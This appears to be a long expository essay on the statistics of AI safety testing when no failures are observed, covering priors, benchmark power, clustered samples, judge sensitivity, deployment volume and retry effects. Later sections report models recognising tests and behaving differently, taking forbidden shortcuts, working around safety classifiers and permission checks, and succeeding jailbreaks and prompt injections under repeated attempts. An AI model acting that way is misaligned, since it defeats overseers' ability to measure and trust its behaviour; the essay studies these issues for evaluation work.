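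Wagenmakers and colleagues show the same sensitivity algebraically. The Bayes factor is the chance of the data under one hypothesis divided by their chance under the other. It is n + 1 in favour of the law when the alternative is uniform, but drops to n/α + 1 when the alternative is the member of their family with an average rate of 1/(α + 1). With α = 100, an average rate of about 1%, the probability of impossibility would be 80% after the 299 trials.

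The prior weight on p = 0 also needs a justification. For the file agent, a file permission that blocks every change to the ledger could provide one. Without such a block, if the program samples from a full softmax, every text within the length limit has some positive probability, so "p = 0" can at best be shorthand for a rate too small to matter.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem, and they look for the justification outside the test results. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed using inspections of requirements and code to estimate the probability that the software contains no relevant faults. If that probability is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however often people use it. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*,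 Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) asked what failure-free tests add. They let the assessor state only that probability and one other point of the prior, then assumed the least favourable prior that fitted. The result was too pessimistic to be of much use in practice, so they suggested that assessors rule out unreasonable priors before seeing the test results.

To see where the pessimism comes from, suppose an assessor gives 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero, 10% to rates between zero and 1 in 10,000, and 40% to higher rates. In the worst case, the whole 10% belongs to rates too close to zero for any feasible test to detect. More clean trials can then rule out only the higher rates, so the guaranteed probability that the rate is exactly zero can never exceed 50/60, or 83%. A formula in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*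 (2025) includes this limit.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any claim a prior probability of exactly 0 or 1, unless logic alone settles it. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

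A tester with a continuous prior breaks the rule by giving p = 0 a probability of zero, and a developer who is certain that the file permission works breaks it by giving p = 0 a probability of one. The developer would have to treat any logged deletion as a logging error, while someone who is 99.9% sure could learn from it. If the log is right, one deletion reduces the probability of p = 0 to zero, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows for universal laws in general. Forecasts change much less. A tester who starts from a uniform prior and sees one deletion in 300 trials still gives the next trial a probability of 300/302, or 99.3%, of being clean.

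### The dispute over informative priors

Statisticians often choose the uniform prior or Jeffreys' prior to keep their own opinions out of the result. Winkler and colleagues argue that this fails when no events have been observed. The supposedly neutral priors differ from one another, and each puts half of its probability on rates above 50%, which few people would consider reasonable for a drug reaction. They recommend an informative prior, based on what is already known.

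Their example is the new contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They chose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgements. Updating this prior with the 167 patients gives a 95% upper bound of 0.11% on the risk, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

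This prior nominally carries only as much information as data from 28 patients, yet it lowers the bound about sixteenfold, mostly because of its shape. Because a is only 0.042, about two-thirds of the prior probability lies on risks below 1 in a million, which neither of the two judgements required. Another curve fitted to the same judgements could give a quite different bound. The example supports using prior knowledge, but it also shows that a formula chosen for convenience can add substantial assumptions without anyone noticing.

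They also object to using the upper bound as a cautious estimate. In their second case, a newborn was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the test's false-alarm rate. Using that bound as the actual rate gives the baby only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With an informative prior, the estimated false-alarm rate is 1/14,000 and the chance is 5.3%. The upper bound was not a cautious estimate here because it made the disorder look less likely. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that raises its first alarm after thousands of quiet runs.

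*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* contains two letters responding to the article. Browne wanted a better shortcut for people who refuse to use a prior, and suggested 3/(n + 1.7). Eddings proposed reporting every rate that makes the data at least 1/k as probable as the best-fitting rate does. With k = 20, this gives the exact 95% zero-failure bound without a prior. Eddings doubted that a probability distribution can represent ignorance, but agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler replied that decisions usually have to be made, so experimenters should commit to a prior and show how other reasonable priors would change the result.

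Others defend the uniform prior as a default. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour it among the supposedly neutral priors, and find that only it and one other common choice agree with the rule of three. Agresti recounts in lecture slides R. A. Fisher's 1956 objection that a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another, which counts against any claim that the uniform prior is neutral. For example, the prior in the first row of the table above spreads belief evenly over rates and the prior in the last row spreads it evenly over their logarithms, and the number of clean trials needed differs by a factor of about 20,000.

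Another reason to show results under several priors is that an AI developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose an optimistic one. A reader who sees only the posterior cannot tell how much of it came from testing. If the report also gives the number of trials and the zero-failure bound, readers can apply their own priors.

### How far a clean benchmark can shift belief

Kaur simplifies the problem to two hypotheses about a model: an elevated rate of harm and an acceptable one, which in the main examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark is the chance of seeing no harms at the elevated rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

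[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n.

The posterior odds of elevated risk are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. For the 520 requests in AdvBench and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 6.8%.

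Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can shift these odds within a fixed budget. A benchmark shifts the odds furthest towards safety when it records no harms. In the two examples, the ceilings are factors of 1.3 and 13.7, and rescoring or averaging the same results cannot raise them.

A clean benchmark needs roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] trials to multiply the odds by a target ratio τ or less, where p is the elevated rate and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it. So with at most 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, a clean benchmark cannot even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks, but does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that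 rare.

This limit depends on the budget and on the chosen pair of hypotheses. For a developer who can run a million trials, the limit is 1 in 720,000. If the acceptable rate were exactly zero, the required number of trials would halve. A judge that also flags borderline outputs can help too, because it makes the event more common. The test then measures a broader event, however.

A single observed harm shifts the odds as well. The table uses 520 trials and an acceptable rate of half the elevated one.

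| Elevated rate | No harms: odds shift by | One harm: odds shift by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards acceptable | 6.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards acceptable | 1.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards acceptable | 1.5 towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards acceptable | 1.9 towards elevated |
| 0.001% | 1.003 towards acceptable | 2.0 towards elevated |

In 520 trials, one harm and zero harms are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. Below that rate, one harm is the stronger evidence, and above it, zero harms is. Kaur notes that when the elevated rate is more than twice the crossing rate, one harm also favors the acceptable rate. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, a tester would expect about five harms, so seeing just one is evidence for the acceptable rate. The two results therefore favor different rates,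 with zero harms the stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, and at 100,000 trials it is about 0.0007%.

The analysis so far compares two rates, but one reproduced example is far stronger evidence against the claim that a model cannot produce an output at all. If the procedure reports a false success 5% of the time, such an example multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 20.

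### The audit of eight suites

Kaur also calculated how often an unsafe model would pass existing tests. The next table gives the chance of a clean result on five of the eight suites in the audit, treating each item as one trial.

| Suite | Items | True harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
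| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench, but the probability that a model which passed has that rate also depends on the prior. If one model in ten had a rate of 0.1% and the rest had a rate of zero, a model that passed would have a 6.2% chance of having the 0.1% rate. If half of all models had that rate, the chance would be 37%.

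Across the eight suites, the power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%. When the harm rate is 8%, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving.

Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates are assumed values based on sparse published estimates, and that the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a clean result on either is weak evidence about harmful output. The calculations also assume nearly independent trials. Kaur extends the formula to skilled search for harmful outputs, but concedes that an adaptive search might scale better with rarity than the theorems allow.

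### Setting the standard by the cost of each mistake

How far the odds must fall depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. The expected cost of release is the probability of elevated risk times the first cost, and the expected cost of delay is the probability of acceptable risk times the second. Release is the cheaper choice when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than

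τ = 1 / (L × prior odds of elevated risk).

In Kaur's example, a regulator treats an unsafe release as L = 100 times worse than a needless delay and starts from even odds, so τ is 0.01. A clean benchmark then needs 915 trials if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Raising L to 1,000 increases the 915 trials to only 1,372, because the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of L.

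Prior odds matter as much as costs in this formula. At the 1% rate, 458 clean trials are enough if the regulator starts from odds of 1 to 10. At odds of 1 to 100, the formula requires no testing, because the regulator already believes the risk is low enough. A developer who uses the rule should therefore publish the prior odds and the reasons for them.

A loss ratio L of 100 also fits poorly with an acceptable rate that is half the elevated one. If damage is proportional to the number of harms, the "unsafe" model does only twice as much damage as the "acceptable" one. A large L makes more sense when the acceptable rate is far below the elevated one, and a clean result is then stronger evidence too. With an acceptable rate of zero, the number of trials needed falls from 915 to 459.

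## When do a thousand samples not count as a thousand trials?

The formulas so far assume independent trials, a judge that misses nothing, and real-world conditions like those in the test. Under these assumptions, 3,000 clean outputs give a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. If an assumption fails, the true bound may be several times higher, or the test may set no bound at all.

### Many samples from few prompts

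Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts, samples 30 outputs from each and sees no events. The 30 outputs from one prompt count as 30 trials for a claim about that prompt, because the program draws each output separately. They count as fewer for a claim about prompts in general, because they share whatever makes that prompt safe or risky. In the extreme case, a prompt produces the event either every time or never. The first output then shows which kind of prompt it is and the other 29 add no information, so the test bounds the share of risky prompts at about 3/100, not 3/3,000.

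Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which Kish proposed in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For clusters of equal size m, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Here each prompt is a cluster. If the choice of prompt makes no difference, ρ is 0, and if all outputs to a prompt agree, ρ is 1. The number of outputs divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4 and 1,000 outputs are worth about 294 independent ones.

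Measured correlations can be higher than that. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people in their answers, sampled each prompt 20 times and found a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval widens only by the square root of the design effect. A zero-failure bound is about 3/n, so it grows by roughly the full design effect.

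Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for the bound, because it is an approximation based on variance and not a real count of trials. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own event rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that one prompt gives m clean outputs is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

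Raising this to the power of the number of prompts gives the chance of a clean test. The bound is the average rate at which that chance is 5%. The table shows the results of both methods for 3,000 clean outputs.

| Prompts × outputs per prompt | Design effect, ρ = 0.1 | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | Outputs to a prompt always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 × 3 | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.30% |
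| 300 × 10 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| 100 × 30 | 0.39% | 0.22% | 2.95% |
| 30 × 100 | 1.1% | 0.44% | 9.5% |

The design effect gives the higher bounds because a few very risky prompts would make the number of events vary a lot. But whether a test comes out clean depends only on whether those prompts produce any events, and sampling them repeatedly would quite likely produce at least one.

Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a clean test because every output has the same score and so there is no variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related questions, but these fail for the same reason, since they are zero after a clean test. The tester has to take ρ from a similar test that produced events, or from a more common event in the same test, such as the file agent changing any file it should have left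 alone.

A safer option is to count each prompt as one trial. If none of 100 prompts produces an event in 30 samples, then with 95% confidence at most 2.95% of such prompts would produce one in 30 samples. The average event rate per output cannot exceed that share, so it is also at most 2.95%, whatever ρ is.

The prompts may also be related. Kaur notes that benchmark authors generate many prompts from a few templates and paraphrases. If the 100 prompts came from ten templates, and all prompts from a template behaved alike, the bound on the share of risky templates would be 26%.

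### More prompts or more samples?

For a fixed number of outputs, the upper bound on the average rate is lowest when each output comes from a different prompt. Each extra sample from the same prompt adds less information than the one before. Under the design effect formula, where ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt, a prompt never counts as more than 1/ρ independent trials, or ten if ρ is 0.1.

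New prompts can be expensive, however, especially if each needs its own simulated office with files and emails. If a new prompt costs C and each run costs c, the design effect implies that the best number of runs per prompt is

√[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a prompt costs $50 and a run costs $1, the most efficient number of runs per prompt is 21 when ρ is 0.1 and 7 when ρ is 0.5.

Repeated sampling is also the way to find prompts that produce the event only occasionally. If a prompt produces it 10% of the time, sampling once will miss it 90% of the time, but sampling 30 times will miss it only 4% of the time.

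### An ambiguous count for Claude 2

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic, whose model card for Claude 2 (2023) reported a test on 328 prompts. On four of them, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the exact 95% interval for the rate of such responses runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 1, or 1,640 in total. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the model's responses to one flagged prompt were harmful. That is far above the average rate, so the harmful responses were clearly clustered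 by prompt. Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by stating the unit and either ρ or the effective sample size. Kaur finds that almost no developer does so.

### Events that the judge misses

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of true events that it flags. If the event rate is p, the judge flags a true event in a share sp of trials. A test with no flags therefore bounds sp at about 3/n, and the bound on p itself is

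3/(sn).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 flags nothing in 3,000 independent trials. These count as only 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800 trials, so the upper bound on the event rate is 3/1,800, or 0.17%, instead of the 0.1% that a judge with perfect sensitivity would give. Reaching 0.1% with this judge would take about 5,000 trials with no flags. False alarms don't weaken the bound, since they only make a test with no flags less likely. They do matter if a person reviews the flagged outputs and clears some of them, because the reviewer can also miss events.

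The usual correction for judge error doesn't help after a null result. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the judge leaves unflagged. If the judge flags nothing and has perfect specificity, the estimate is zero whether the sensitivity is 0.9 or 0.1. The tester has to correct the upper bound instead. Even when there are flags, the correction becomes unstable with a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that its variance grows with one over the square of the denominator, so halving the denominator quadruples the variance.

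To measure sensitivity, a tester needs a set of known events. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine governments and the EU), recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A representative sample contains too few examples of a rare event. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, people would have to label 100,000 outputs to find about 100 events.

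Testers can instead collect events from a model that produces them often, or plant them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) pairs correct records of an agent's work with versions containing a deliberate error. It measures how often judges miss the errors, and reports this rate separately for the errors with the highest potential for harm. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

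The judge's measured sensitivity is also uncertain. Suppose the judge catches 60 of 100 known events. The lower 97.5% confidence limit on its sensitivity is then 0.497. After 3,000 trials with no flags, the upper 97.5% limit on the flagged rate is 3.689/3,000. Dividing that by 0.497 gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the true event rate, which is valid at 95% confidence because each limit uses half of the permitted 5% error. Treating the sensitivity as exactly 0.6 gave 0.17%.

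*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem by simulation. Its judge, which decided whether two peer reviews made a similar point, recognised 61 of 70 true matches. The paper repeated its calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new value for the judge's sensitivity from the range consistent with that result. It also had to assume that the judge's error rates applied to pairs of human reviews, which the calibration set did not include.

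Recent measurements of model judges' accuracy vary widely. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labeled 270 responses that a model had already judged. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this divides the 26 harmful responses the judge missed by all 270 responses instead of by the harmful ones alone. The paper's other figures imply that the judge caught about 169 of 195 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 87%. The responses it missed involved subtle forms of harm.

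Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report a far worse result in *Catching One in Five*, a study of their employer's food-ordering agent. An automated gate decides whether the agent passes. It flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in that batch. Someone who saw only the gate's output would have calculated an upper bound of about 3% on the share of faulty conversations.

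The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the engineers had never connected its scores to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing response or a breach of a fixed check. The example shows that s has to cover every step between an event and the final count, though it shows little about how well models judge.

An average sensitivity can also hide a type of event that the judge never catches. Suppose the file agent's log records when the ledger is deleted but not when it is overwritten. If 60% of the known events were deletions, the measured sensitivity is 0.6, yet the test sets no bound on overwriting. Asking the same judge again is unlikely to help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from various models on one benchmark and found correlations of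 0.50 to 0.93 between the ratings, which made the ten equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Test prompts and real prompts

One way to link test inputs to real ones is to assume that no type of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The event rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test, and the bound becomes 3c/n. If c is 10, 3,000 trials without the event support a bound of 1%.

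If some real inputs resemble nothing in the test, no value of c is large enough. In the worst case, all of these inputs produce the event. If they make up 1% of use, the bound after 3,000 clean trials is about 1.1%, and further testing on the old inputs cannot bring it below 1%.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from people trying to cause harm. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

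### New versions and settings

A bound also applies only to the model tested. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models from three families. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but only 18 of these drew harmful responses from all seven models, and 159 drew them from exactly one. Finding no failures in one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Model size did not consistently predict safety either. The larger model was safer in the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of harmful responses in its family.

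Successive versions from one developer can also differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model handled such requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes each conversation) used on Anthropic's website. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a bound measured on one may not hold for the other.

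If a developer updates the model halfway through a test of 3,000 trials and the action never occurs, the upper bound of 0.1% applies only to the average rate of the two versions. The new version alone has 1,500 trials, so its bound is 0.2%. Changing the sampling settings during the test causes the same problem. In the three-token example at the start, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes the least likely token about 15 times as probable.

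### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to distinguish test inputs from real ones even when they match in every respect the tester considered. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model avoids an action only when it recognises a test, the action may never appear in testing, however many trials are run, and still occur in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model several questions about whether a record came from a test. A model's score is the probability that it judges a randomly chosen test more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. These scores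 show what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Developers and evaluators have already set results aside for this reason. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often stated that it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, so clustering would have been a problem as well. If all variants of a scenario produced the same behaviour, a clean result would put an upper bound of 63% on the share of risky scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to issue an alignment assessment of another frontier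 model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Counting such statements understates awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". For a later model, Mythos 5.2, the company also examined internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the result that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. The direction is not obvious, since Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

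Evidence about the size of the effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress such statements, the model in some cases became more likely to take harmful actions.

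The largest recent difference comes from a tentative forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, peralice told the models in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was one task and an unusually blunt cue, so the fivefold drop is not a general correction factor. But the comparison shows that a cue's effect can differ greatly between versions.

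A tester can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without such cues. A very rare event would probably not occur in either version, so the comparison has to use a more common behaviour and assume that the rare one responds the same way.

Records of real use avoid much of this difficulty. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But that figure counts only the cases the monitor caught, and completions from the same session are not independent trials.

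## How does the number of uses in deployment change the answer?

After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 0.1%. If the rate were that high, an office that runs the file agent ten times a day would lose a ledger about every 100 days, and a million customer runs would lead to about 1,000 lost ledgers. The deployment volume, N, is the number of times the system will be used during the period a claim covers.

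### From a rate to a number of events

If the average event rate is p, the expected number of events in N uses is Np, whether or not the uses are independent. If they are independent and share the same rate, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.

The expected number of harmful outputs, Np, is close to the probability of at least one when Np is small, but not when Np is large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* equates the two in an example with a million queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and 37% have none.

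| Clean trials | 95% bound on the rate | Expected events in 1,000 uses, at most | Expected events in 1 million uses, at most | Chance of any event in 1 million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

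These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be far lower or zero. But *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, at the current scale of use, events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

### Working backwards from a clean deployment

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a million uses carry less than a 10% chance of any event. At the highest acceptable rate, (1 − p)^N is 0.9. The test must be large enough that a system with this rate would pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n must be 0.05. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing gives

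n/N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4.

The developer therefore needs about 28 million clean trials. For any deployment volume, the test must have about 28 times as many trials as the deployment has uses. This ratio falls to 4.3 if the developer accepts a 50% chance of an event, and rises to 298 if the developer accepts only a 1% chance.

Running enough trials is feasible for a small deployment. An agent that will run only 100 times needs 2,844 clean trials. For a widely used product, developers would have to run the system many more times before release than all its customers will afterwards.

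### Predicting the next N uses

If a system never performs the action in n trials, Laplace's rule with a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + N + 1) that it won't perform it in the next N uses either. That probability is about one half when N equals n, but only 0.3% for a million uses after 3,000 trials.

The tester needs about nine million clean trials to raise that chance to 90%. Making the deployment acceptable even if the true rate equals the upper bound takes 28 million. The first figure is smaller because the prediction averages over every rate that is still plausible, and most of these are well below the bound.

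The choice of prior matters more as N grows beyond n. The table shows three predictions after the same 3,000 clean trials.

| Prior | Next 3,000 uses all clean | Next million uses all clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 5.5% |
| 50% on a rate of exactly zero, the rest uniform | 99.98% | 99.97% |

The third tester is so confident because the prior gives almost no probability to very low nonzero rates. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million uses would still produce about ten events.

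### Users who try again

Some users press "regenerate" when they dislike an answer, and an attacker can write a program that tries thousands of times. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing the event, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, this chance is 1% for ten attempts and 63% for 1,000.

In practice, some attempts are much more likely to succeed than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The shortfall at 100 attempts suggests that some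 attacks work easily and others almost never do. Newer models may do better. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

Researchers who test programming ability measure the effect of retries with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

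1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. With one success in ten samples, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed 10% rate into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 41%, and Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased. The best temperature also rose with k. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, so a safety test at low temperature may understate what a persistent user can obtain.

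Pass@k is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer at least once in k attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks* measured this on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). With a single greedy output, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The share rose from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

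False alarms build up over retries too. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of safe prompts would have at least one flag after 10,000 samples each. Someone should therefore check the flagged outputs before treating the share of flagged prompts as a measure of harm.

When users retry a request, they often reword it. In the same paper, another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective paraphrase raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

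### More attempts than the test made

A tester who samples each prompt 16 times may want to know what would happen after 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that, apart from some special cases, the pooled counts from n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, no matter how many tasks are tested.

Suppose that in one system, one prompt in 1,000 always produces the event and the others never do, while in another, every prompt produces it 0.1% of the time. Sampling each prompt once cannot distinguish these systems, however many prompts are tested. After 1,000 attempts per prompt, 0.1% of prompts will have produced the event at least once in the first system, compared with 63% in the second.

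Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 samples per problem to calculate what share of problems could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the results of 16 attempts. The highest share compatible with those results was between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest, depending on the model and problem set. With 64 attempts, the ranges for the two sets of mathematics results narrowed to about 3%.

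Their method also gives a cautious bound after a null result. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 30 clean samples each, the bound was that at least 97.05% of such prompts would stay clean for 30 attempts. With ten times as many attempts, or 300 per prompt, at least 0.9705^10, or 74%, would stay clean, so a user could succeed on up to 26% of prompts.

More precise forecasts need an assumption about how success rates vary between prompts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted curves to the share of problems solved as the number of samples grew, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traced the shape of such curves to how single-attempt success rates vary across problems. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the rates for different harmful requests follow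 a beta distribution. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests on which a jailbreak would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline.

This approach only works if the trials include some successes. If every success count is zero, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all its weight on a success probability of zero and predicts that no attempt will succeed, however many are made.

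### Forecasting the riskiest query

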